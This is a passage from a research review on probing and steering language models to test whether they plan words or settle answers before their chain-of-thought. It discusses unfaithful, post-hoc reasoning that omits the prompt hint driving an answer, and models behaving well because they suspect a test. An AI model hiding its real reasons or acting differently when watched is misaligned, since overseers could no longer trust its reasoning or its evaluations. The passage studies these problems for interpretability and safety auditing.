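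Eliasof calls the later stage "comparison", but a model could instead score each option separately and give the highest-scoring one. Changing one option's representation would then change its score, and possibly the answer, even if the model never compared what the options mean or lead to.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, tested models that select actions, such as which tool to use. Letting a model attend to the other candidates didn't consistently work better than scoring each one alone. In artificial tasks where the relations between candidates mattered, some models learned to use them, but only after training aimed at those relations. A model's access to all the options is therefore weak evidence that it compares them.

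Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, come closer to the consequences of each option. They stopped reasoning models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B, partway through maths problems, at points where the next token was especially uncertain. For each next token $t$ with a probability of at least 1%, they had the model continue 128 times and recorded the share of correct final answers, $v(x,t)$, where $x$ is the text so far. They then subtracted the average over all the candidates at that point:

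$$\Delta v(x,t)=v(x,t)-\frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{t'\in C(x)}v(x,t')$$

$C(x)$ is the set of candidates. A positive value means that the token leads to a correct answer more often than the other candidates do. The gap between the best and worst candidates was modest, averaging 7.3 percentage points.

Linear probes predicted these values better than chance and better than baselines that used only the token's probability or its embedding. The model's activations therefore contain some information about where a token is likely to lead, before the model has written the rest of the solution. When the researchers used the probes to guide the choice of tokens, the model reached the correct answer more often.

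However, the main experiments added each candidate to the text in a separate run and read its activation only afterwards. An activation that exists only after a token is in the text can't have influenced the choice of that token. The improvement under the probes' guidance also suggests that the model doesn't fully use this information when it chooses without them.

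## Is the answer already settled before the model writes out its reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A model asked whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible might write that Mbappe plays soccer, that "studs up" describes a soccer tackle, and that the answer is therefore yes. If a probe already finds "yes" at the end of the question, that answer may already be fixed, and the reasoning that follows may only justify it. But "yes" may also be a first guess that would change if the reasoning supported "no".

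*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes the correct answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and the answer it favours at a particular moment. The paper defines a model as committed once it clearly favours the answer it will eventually give and doesn't change again. A probe that finds the correct answer early may be detecting any of the three.

### Probes at the end of the question

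In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the model's answer in its activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe used the difference between the average activations for questions the model later answered "yes" and those it answered "no". They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

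The table gives the range across the five models. The last column shows how often a correct answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots.

| Question | Probe AUC | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | None | 0–2% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 1 point | 2–14% |
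| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 9 points | 10–52% |
| Does this follow from the clues? | 0.688–0.878 | 10 points | 0–20% |

In general, the less a model gained from reasoning, the better the probe could predict its answer beforehand. But an answer the probe can predict may still depend on the reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B on sports questions, the probe scored 0.956, yet removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. Conversely, the probe did worst on the logic questions, where removing the reasoning changed few answers. The models may have worked out those answers only when the prompt called for them, a few tokens after the colon.

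Cox and colleagues compared the probe with chance, not with a reader who sees only the question, but their accuracy figures partly make up for this. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, so a reader who always knew the right answer would often have been wrong about the model's answer. The probe scored 0.988, so it must have predicted many of the model's mistakes. This is good evidence that the early signal concerns the model's own answer, although a program trained on the questions and the model's answers might learn to predict the same mistakes from the wording.

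*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictors that read only the visible text, but on a different target: whether the model's eventual answer would be correct. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, the probe predicted this with an AUC of 0.758. Across questions, it didn't beat every text-only predictor.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". They tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and kept only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Before the reasoning began, their probes could predict a switch to the hinted option about as well as GPT-5-nano could after reading all of the reasoning. The probes' success may partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since a model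 is probably easier to sway when it is unsure.

A second probe was designed to identify the hinted option itself. At the end of the reasoning, it did so more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had rejected the hint. An option that is easy to decode just before the model answers is therefore not always the one it chooses.

The early signal may form while the model reads the options. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports that models from three families record, at the separator after each option, how correct that option seems. A model could therefore favour one option by the end of a multiple-choice question, before it writes anything.

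### Easy and hard questions

Researchers can also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence, using four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. When the task was to choose a tool, 87% to 99% of answers were the same at every point, including before the first sentence. This fell to 50% to 68% for multiple-choice questions and 8% to 31% for numerical maths problems. Part of this difference comes from the format, because a model with four options has fewer ways to change its answer than one that can give any number.

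In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the format the same by giving DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science. On the recall questions, both probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning of the reasoning. On the science questions, both methods started near chance and improved gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, a probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

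For 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with at least 90% confidence from the first step to the last. When asked what "New World Order" meant, for example, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. On a question about Python, however, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an option that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning turned to a difference in Python 3, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

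Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when it continues without revealing an answer that the model already strongly favours. They measured this by comparing the probe with a second model that read the reasoning and reported when the text indicated an answer. This comparison shows how late the text reveals the answer, but not whether a reader could guess it from the question alone, because the second model could reply "N/A" and was given no incentive to solve the question itself. On easy questions, a knowledgeable reader might have guessed DeepSeek-R1's answer as early as the probe did.

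Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. On the remaining maths, logic and science problems, the model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% of the way through in GPT-OSS-20B. Before the jump, GPT-OSS-20B often favoured another answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned it, so a model can give an early answer a high probability before it has settled on one.

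These wrong guesses often recurred when GPT-OSS-20B solved the same maths problem several times. The sets of abandoned answers had a median overlap of 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some problems seem to lead the model to particular wrong answers.

### What a forced answer can miss

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can distort the result. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three training stages of Olmo 3 7B on sums of four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the correct total before any reasoning, but their accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of runs in any test group had reached a correct answer that they kept from then on. Dalton warns that the drop doesn't mean the model had lost the answer, because a request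 for the total in the middle of a written addition may produce a partial result.

A model's reasoning can still matter after its answer last changes. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after that point. The model could have been checking its work in that text, and might have changed its answer if it had found an error.

Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text mattered less, but it could still affect the answer. The comparison somewhat favours the runs with later changes, because they kept the earlier reasoning intact, while the others had to answer straight from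 the altered part.

Wrong answers help test this, because an early signal for a wrong answer can't just reflect early detection of the right one. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option took the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it. In the rest, it took a lasting lead only later, so the reasoning was not simply a justification of an early choice.

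### Steering the answer

If the early signal is a settled answer, changing it should change the final answer. Cox and colleagues added their probe's "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the models wrote. This changed answers more often than adding random directions of the same size in all five models. It had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on its reasoning. Even on questions about anachronisms, where a probe scored above 0.9 on this model, adding the probe's direction changed answers little more often than adding random ones. The probe could predict the answer early, but the model may have relied more on what it wrote afterwards.

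*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted this choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The prompt lists the available tools, so a reader could often predict the choice too. The team then steered the models towards or away from a tool call. Each figure in the table is the number of choices, out of 100 examples, that changed at the greatest steering strength tested.

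| Model and set of tasks | Towards a call | Away from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A direction for an unrelated true-or-false choice changed none of the tested choices, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the changes seen with the relevant direction. But the relevant direction left many choices unchanged, especially in GLM on When2Call.

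The reasoning often changed along with the choice. A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only tool could set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other models classified the changes in reasoning. They agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the new reasoning relied mainly on invented facts or intentions.

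Steering also changed Qwen3-4B's choice more often when it reasoned than when it answered directly, for example in 62% versus 29% of cases. This suggests that steering works partly through the written reasoning, although the longer text also gave the researchers more tokens to steer.

In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, steering sometimes changed the arguments and sometimes only the conclusion. One model supported its new answer by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player. Another correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that said so. In a sample of 200 changed answers, an AI judge found 47 that followed from false premises, 40 that contradicted true premises, and 108 that had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The 47 fit Cox and colleagues' argument that the invented premises show intact reasoning. In the 108, which are more than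 half the sample, steering seems to have damaged the reasoning as well as redirected it.

Both teams derived their directions from activations before the reasoning, but added them throughout the text that followed. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the final token directly. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the answer token's direction changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, but a model may also need that direction simply to write the answer. A more decisive experiment would change only the last activation before the reasoning. If the arguments and the answer then changed together, the early state would have influenced both.

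### Changing the reasoning

In the reverse test, Cox and colleagues left the early answer in place and replaced the models' reasoning with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this overturned 52% to 78% of correct answers, even though the probe had predicted the models' answers almost perfectly and reasoning had hardly improved accuracy. On questions about acceptable actions, it overturned only 10% to 38%. An early answer can therefore determine the final answer when the reasoning is left alone, but still be overturned by reasoning that contradicts it.

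Dalton found something similar with ten addition problems that two versions of Olmo could solve without reasoning. When given a complete but wrong solution, the earlier version repeated the wrong total all ten times and the final version seven times.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) altered single digits in GPT-OSS-20B's written steps as it added three-digit numbers. On average, the next result followed the altered digit only 39% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the altered sum, it gave the original sum about half the time.

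When the model could continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 44 of 60 cases and followed it to a wrong total in two. In eight others, it gave the right total despite the faulty steps. In the remaining six, it worked the error into a new calculation. For example, after the researchers changed "252 + 175" to "252 + 500", the model added "- 325" and reached the correct total of 427.

Kang and colleagues count this as justifying an answer the model already had. It may be a small plan, with a known total shaping the step that leads to it, but the model could also have repaired the step without knowing the total, because 500 minus 325 is 175, the number in the question.

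The researchers also suspect that altering the text changes how the model works. When they made the same change inside the middle layers, the model mostly followed the altered number. Perhaps it detects an error in the text in its early layers and then relies on other information. If so, tests with altered text underestimate how much a model normally depends on its written reasoning.

### A settled answer and the text before it

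A model may settle on an answer early without that answer influencing the reasoning it then writes. If DeepSeek-R1 would have reviewed the "New World Order" options the same way while favouring a different one, its early answer was not a plan for the review. The premises invented under steering are evidence that an imposed answer can shape the arguments leading to it, but they don't show how often a model's own early answer has that effect.

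Even if a model's answer forms during the reasoning, its written reasons may be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect what led to the answer. One model in Mirtaheri and Belkin's study chose A without a hint and B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct, but its reasoning never mentioned the tag. A reader couldn't learn from that reasoning why the model chose B, even if the model hadn't settled on B until the last sentence.

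## What would a convincing test of planning look like?

A convincing test has to combine controls, because a readout of "away" at a line break has several possible explanations and any one control rules out only some of them. For example, a text-only baseline can show that a probe detects more than a reader could guess, but not that the model uses what the probe detects. The order of the controls also matters, because there is little point in studying how a model uses a word if the probe has only picked up the topic of the prompt. None of the studies described so far uses all the controls below.

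### Choosing the target before looking

Anyone who searches a large model for signs of a plan will probably find some. Suppose researchers try 3,000 combinations of 30 layers, 20 token positions and 5 steering strengths. If each combination has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, about 150 will do so even if the model doesn't plan. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which word to look for, where to look and what would count as success. If they don't know the best layer, they can choose it using one set of prompts and test it on another.

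Maar and colleagues picked the layer and position where steering worked best, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Sion was stricter, fixing the probe and scoring rule, sealing the test data and evaluating the probe on them only once. For the redesigned graphs, Sion chose the layer where a probe could best read the first state on the chosen branch, so the choice couldn't favour any particular result for the rejected branch.

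Researchers also need to specify exactly what they think the model has planned. If they accept any word that rhymes with "fright", they are testing for a planned sound. To test for a planned word, they have to predict a specific word, such as "night", and count other rhymes, such as "light", as misses.

### Why high probe accuracy can mislead

The next step is to compare the probe with predictors that have no access to the activations. One should use the prompt text, another only word frequencies, and a third the list of candidate answers, if there is one. Ma and Rui used a word-frequency baseline for ordinary text, but for couplets they mainly compared probes at different positions. That comparison doesn't show how often a reader would guess the rhyme from the first line.

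The probe itself can also be the problem, because a flexible enough probe can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

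$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are similarly accurate, but the network with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that low selectivity leaves open whether the information is present.

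Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes each word easier to identify. The same could happen in planning studies, which often compare probe accuracy across layers and positions.

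Random labels have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in it but can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on random tags and looked like the least selective of those tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. A high score on random labels is therefore a reason for caution, but the probe may still be useful.

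In a test of planning, shuffling the labels has to leave the likely shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of thought will succeed. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

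In couplets, the obvious shortcut for a probe is the rhyme sound. Researchers could shuffle the final words only among couplets whose first lines rhyme, so that "away" and "grey" swap places but both still follow a line ending in an "-ay" sound. If a probe predicts the shuffled words as well as the real ones, it has detected the rhyme sound but not the model's choice of word.

### Prompts that differ only in the target

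An echo is easier to detect when prompts are written in pairs that differ in the expected word and as little else as possible. Ma and Rui's "fright" and "fear" prompts come close to this, but a tool that only picks up the last word of the line would still give different readouts for the two.

A stricter pair uses the same words in a different order. "Ana expects rain, not cold, so Ana takes" should continue with "an umbrella", and "Ana expects cold, not rain, so Ana takes" with "a coat". If the model only echoed "rain" and "cold", the readout would be much the same for both sentences. To get both right, a probe needs information about which weather Ana expects.

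Such pairs also make the later interventions easier to interpret. The two prompts differ in little besides the target, so when researchers copy an activation from one run to the other, it can carry over few other differences.

### Inserting the other word

Researchers can now replace the activation at the chosen point with the one from the other prompt, and let the model continue. They should count how often the new target appears, because almost any disturbance can make the old one disappear. They also need to compare the result with other replacements:

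- zeros, to see what happens when the information at that point is missing,
- the original activation plus a random change of the same size as the real one, to see what any change of that size does, and
- an activation from an unrelated sentence, to see what happens when the activation is realistic but has the wrong content.

When Ma and Rui inserted zeros or an unrelated sentence, the new rhyme almost never appeared. Across all their pairs of prompts, the upper limit of the confidence interval was at most 17% in any layer. The real replacement produced the new rhyme in up to 90% of lines in Qwen3 32B and 96% in Gemma 3 27B, but they plotted this result only for the "fright" and "fear" pair.

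Repeating the replacement at different positions and layers then shows where it works. An effect in the earliest layers at the first rhyme word is little more than an edit to the prompt, and an effect at the last token before the rhyme may just change the next word directly. A planning site should lie between these extremes. In Gemma 3 27B, replacement at the comma between the first rhyme word and the line break had almost no effect, so the model doesn't use every token after the rhyme word in the same way.

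The words before the target have to change as well, and in a way that helps. Let $w$ be the words that the model originally wrote before its target, $w'$ the words it wrote after the intervention, and $t'$ the new target. The unmodified model then gives the probability $p$ of $t'$ after each version, without seeing the first line:

$$\Delta=\log p(t'\mid w')-\log p(t'\mid w)$$

If the original words give the new target a probability of 1% and the new words give it 8%, $\Delta$ is log 8, or about 2.1. An average $\Delta$ clearly above zero means the new words lead up to the new target better than the original words did. Maar and colleagues' completion test works on the same principle, but counts any word with the right rhyme. The test must be run on the unmodified model, without the first line. Otherwise, the model can find the rhyme again regardless of the words in between, as it could in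 Hanna and Ameisen's test.

### The right result for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce the expected word through a process that the model doesn't normally use. One cause is that interventions often create activations that never occur in ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a model's natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

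Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce unnatural activations, including differences of averages and dictionary features. They also mention that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15. Unnatural activations are harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but they become a problem if it switches on an otherwise inactive route that happens to lead to the expected answer.

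In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers would notice such hidden routes by planting them in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen then used a method that trains a direction to produce the desired answer. For the types of route that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task came mainly from the hidden routes.

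Measuring how far an altered activation lay from the nearest natural ones didn't reveal which interventions worked through a hidden route. On the pronoun task, those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. A better check was to keep each later neuron's activity within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect remained. But this check became unreliable when every neuron was within its range and only the combination was unusual.

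These routes were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, for a version of the trained method designed to avoid the direction the model probably uses. Directions that researchers train to produce a result therefore deserve more suspicion than activations copied from a real run.

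A direction can also contain the answer. For example, Maar and colleagues' direction for "elephant" may have contained "an". One solution is to build the direction from two groups of prompts that need the same article.

The third problem is the choice of steering strength. Nainani and colleagues tried a range of strengths and accepted a group of features if any strength had the required effects without producing nonsense, which makes a group more likely to pass by chance. A difference of averages has a natural strength of 1, because adding it once moves one group's average exactly to the other's. Maar and colleagues instead multiplied it by 1.5 because this worked more consistently. Researchers could fix the strength at 1 in advance or report the results for every strength they tried.

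### Removing the word

If inserting an activation from the "fear" prompt at the line break changes the rhyme, then information at that position is sufficient to change it. But the model may not use that information when it runs normally, and Ma and Rui acknowledge that their patching leaves this open. To test whether the information is necessary, researchers have to remove it and see whether the model does worse.

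Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a removal test for BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the probe's direction from the activation:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

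A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the information lowered accuracy by less than one point. The rest of the model therefore hardly used this information, even though it was easy to decode.

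Removing detailed parts of speech, by contrast, cut accuracy from 94% to 12%. This required deleting 585 directions, and deleting 585 random ones cut accuracy to 56%, so part of the drop came from the number of directions deleted. As another control, the researchers gave the part-of-speech labels back to the model and retrained the part that came after the deletion. Accuracy returned to 93%, which suggests the labels alone could make up for the loss.

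Many studies delete only one direction, which isn't enough when an activation stores the same fact in more than one (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). For example, the activation $(y, y)$ stores a fact twice. If a probe reads the first number and researchers delete it, they get $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe and the model can both still read the fact from the second number.

Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on two tasks, one of which was to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which on its own would have made the information seem almost irrelevant. But in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% for random deletions of the same size.

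Repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, so the model might still use the information in another form. Repeated deletion can also remove too much. On a bracket-counting task, Jiang had to delete 100 of 128 directions, and deleting the same number of random directions also did serious damage.

The evidence that a model has planned a word is much stronger if inserting that word's representation steers the line towards the word and removing it makes the line less likely to get there. Either result alone is weaker evidence. A model may need a representation of "this is a poem" to rhyme at all, even though that representation doesn't determine which word it chooses. It may also respond to a rhyme inserted at the line break even though it can rhyme without one there.

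### Closing off other routes

Sometimes removing a word has no effect because the model can get the same information elsewhere. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to particular tokens. When they blocked the second line's access to both the first rhyme word and the line break, the model rhymed poorly. With either one available, it rhymed well and led up to the rhyme well, though it led up to the rhyme best with both. A removal test at the line break alone might therefore have missed a plan there, because the model could still use the first rhyme word.

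A better test would stop the second line from attending to the first rhyme word, and then remove the rhyme at the line break. The line break must still be able to attend to the rhyme word, or it will have no rhyme to store. For comparison, researchers could block attention to an unimportant word in the first line.

Blocking one route can make the model use a backup that it doesn't usually use. If removing the candidate word at the line break has an effect only when the other route is blocked, the model can use the line break but may not normally depend on it. Researchers should therefore report results with the other route both open and blocked.

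### Counting prompts, not samples

A model can write any number of continuations of the same prompt, but these aren't independent tests. If "fright" and "fear" happen to work especially well, 1,000 lines from that pair will mostly show that this pair works. The usual formula for the effective number of independent samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompt pairs, $m$ the number of lines per pair, and $\rho$ the correlation between results from the same pair. With 5 pairs, 20 lines each and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 lines are worth about 21 independent ones. Even with unlimited lines per pair, the figure can't exceed 25. With 40 pairs and 20 lines each, it is about 167.

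Ma and Rui accounted for this by resampling their five pairs, which gave a confidence interval of 48% to 78% for their peak result in Gemma 3 27B. Treating the 100 lines as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 53% to 72%.

The wording of a prompt can reverse a conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a method for measuring whether models recognise that someone is testing them. The method compares activations on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël kept the task the same and combined six wordings of each kind of prompt. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the method's score and model size was 0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another.

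On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the comparison between models was 0.018 with one wording. Noël estimated that unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Claims that planning increases with model size also need to be tested with many wordings.

### A worked example

The sentences about Ana can serve as the basis for a full test. All the numbers in this example are invented.

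The researchers write 60 pairs of unfinished sentences, and each pair has its own two nouns. As in the example about Ana, the two sentences in a pair use the same words in a different order, and one calls for a noun that takes "a" while the other calls for a noun that takes "an". Neither noun appears in the prompt. Each prompt begins with the same two finished sentences, one using "a" and one using "an", to show the pattern. The researchers confirm that the model normally gives the intended nouns, choose a layer using 20 of the pairs, and keep the other 40 for the test.

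They measure at "takes", the last word of the prompt. The model still has to write the article before the noun, so a plan for "umbrella" should make "an" more likely. They choose a layer where a probe can identify the noun but can't yet identify the article for nouns it wasn't trained on, because in a later layer the activation might already contain the decision to write "an".

The researchers then take four measurements:

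1. They test whether a probe can tell which of the two nouns each sentence calls for.
2. They add open prompts, such as "Ana is going out, so Ana takes", where the text doesn't settle the answer. They check whether the probe predicts the model's choice better than a predictor that sees only the text.
3. They subtract the average activation for sentences that end in "an apple" from the average for those that end in "an umbrella". Both groups need "an", so the article should largely cancel out. They add this difference once to the sentences that call for "a coat".
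4. They train probes to distinguish between nouns that take the same article, and delete directions until new probes fail. This should remove the noun from the activation but leave any separate information about the article. They do it with attention from "takes" back to "rain" and "cold" open, and again with it blocked in the later layers.

The table shows what they might find under four explanations. For the last measurement, it gives the result with attention open.

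| Measurement | Planning | Prediction | Echo | Post-hoc processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the noun (chance is 50%) | 92% | 92% | 53% | 92% |
| Model's choice in open prompts: probe / text only | 81% / 62% | 63% / 62% | 61% / 62% | 81% / 62% |
| "An" in "coat" sentences after adding "umbrella" (normally 4%) | 58% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| "An" in "umbrella" sentences after removing the noun (normally 93%) | 34% | 90% | 92% | 91% |

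In the planning column, both adding and removing the noun affect the article. For comparison, adding a random direction leaves "an" at 5% in the "coat" sentences, and deleting equally many random directions leaves it at 91% in the "umbrella" sentences. The rise in "an" appears in 36 of the 40 pairs, so it doesn't depend on a few prompts.

The researchers also need to check which noun follows. If most of the changed sentences end in "an umbrella", the added direction has probably influenced both the article and the noun. If they end in "an overcoat", the direction may have promoted the article alone. A sentence ending in "a umbrella" would mean that the direction changed the noun without affecting the article.

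If the model is only predicting the noun, the noun is readable inside the model, but a predictor that sees only the text guesses it equally well. Changing the noun at "takes" makes no difference, because the model can work out "umbrella" again from the prompt when it needs it. A mere echo of the prompt's words fails the first measurement, because the two sentences in a pair contain the same words.

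The post-hoc column matches the planning column until the researchers intervene. In the post-hoc case, the probe detects the model's own choice, but the noun it detects at "takes" doesn't influence the article. To confirm that this noun is only a trace of a choice made elsewhere, the researchers could swap the activations at "rain" and "cold". The article, the noun and the readout at "takes" should then change together.

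If removing the noun had an effect only when attention to "rain" and "cold" was blocked, the result would fit none of the four columns. It would mean that the model can use the noun at "takes" to choose the article, but normally has another way to choose it.

### Matching controls to rival explanations

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky find in a large search | Choose the target, position, layer and strength before the test | The effect appears on new prompts |
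| Prediction of a likely word | Predictors that see only the text or word frequencies | The probe predicts the model's choice better |
| A probe that memorises or infers the word | Shuffled labels, and a predictor with only the candidate list | Both do clearly worse than the probe on real labels |
| Echo of the prompt | Paired prompts with the same words and different targets | The readout changes with the target |
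| General disturbance | Zeros, random changes and an unrelated sentence | Only the matching activation produces the new target |
| Direct push on the last word | An earlier position, and a check of the words in between | Those words change to suit the new target |
| A route that only the intervention activates | Natural steering strength, and later neurons kept in their normal range | The effect remains |
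| Post-hoc processing | Removal, with other routes open and then closed | The target and the words leading to it become less likely, even with the other routes open |

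## What can a readout not tell about a model's intentions?

Developers have begun to use readouts in safety tests. If a model behaves well while the word "fake" is active inside it, it may be behaving well because it suspects it is being tested. This interpretation assumes that the word expresses a belief of the model's and that the belief affects its behavior. Some experiments with harmless tasks show that a readout establishes neither assumption.

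### Words without a role, and tasks without words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model had to continue the passage, check whether it switched languages, name its language, or answer a question that depended on the language, such as who a famous author in that language is. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks.

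The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens. The model now named French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as the author. But when continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

A swap can fail just because it is too weak. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original word had been weakly active. A weak swap probably doesn't explain the result for the Spanish passages, because the same swap changed the answers to other questions about them. The model probably doesn't need the label "Spanish" to continue a text when it can use the Spanish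 words in it.

An auditor who assumed that the model uses every readable word would get a false positive when a label is accurate but doesn't guide the continuation.

When the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right places. It must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at 20 positions. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S", although it never wrote a number.

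| Task | Could the lens read the relevant word? | Did swapping it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
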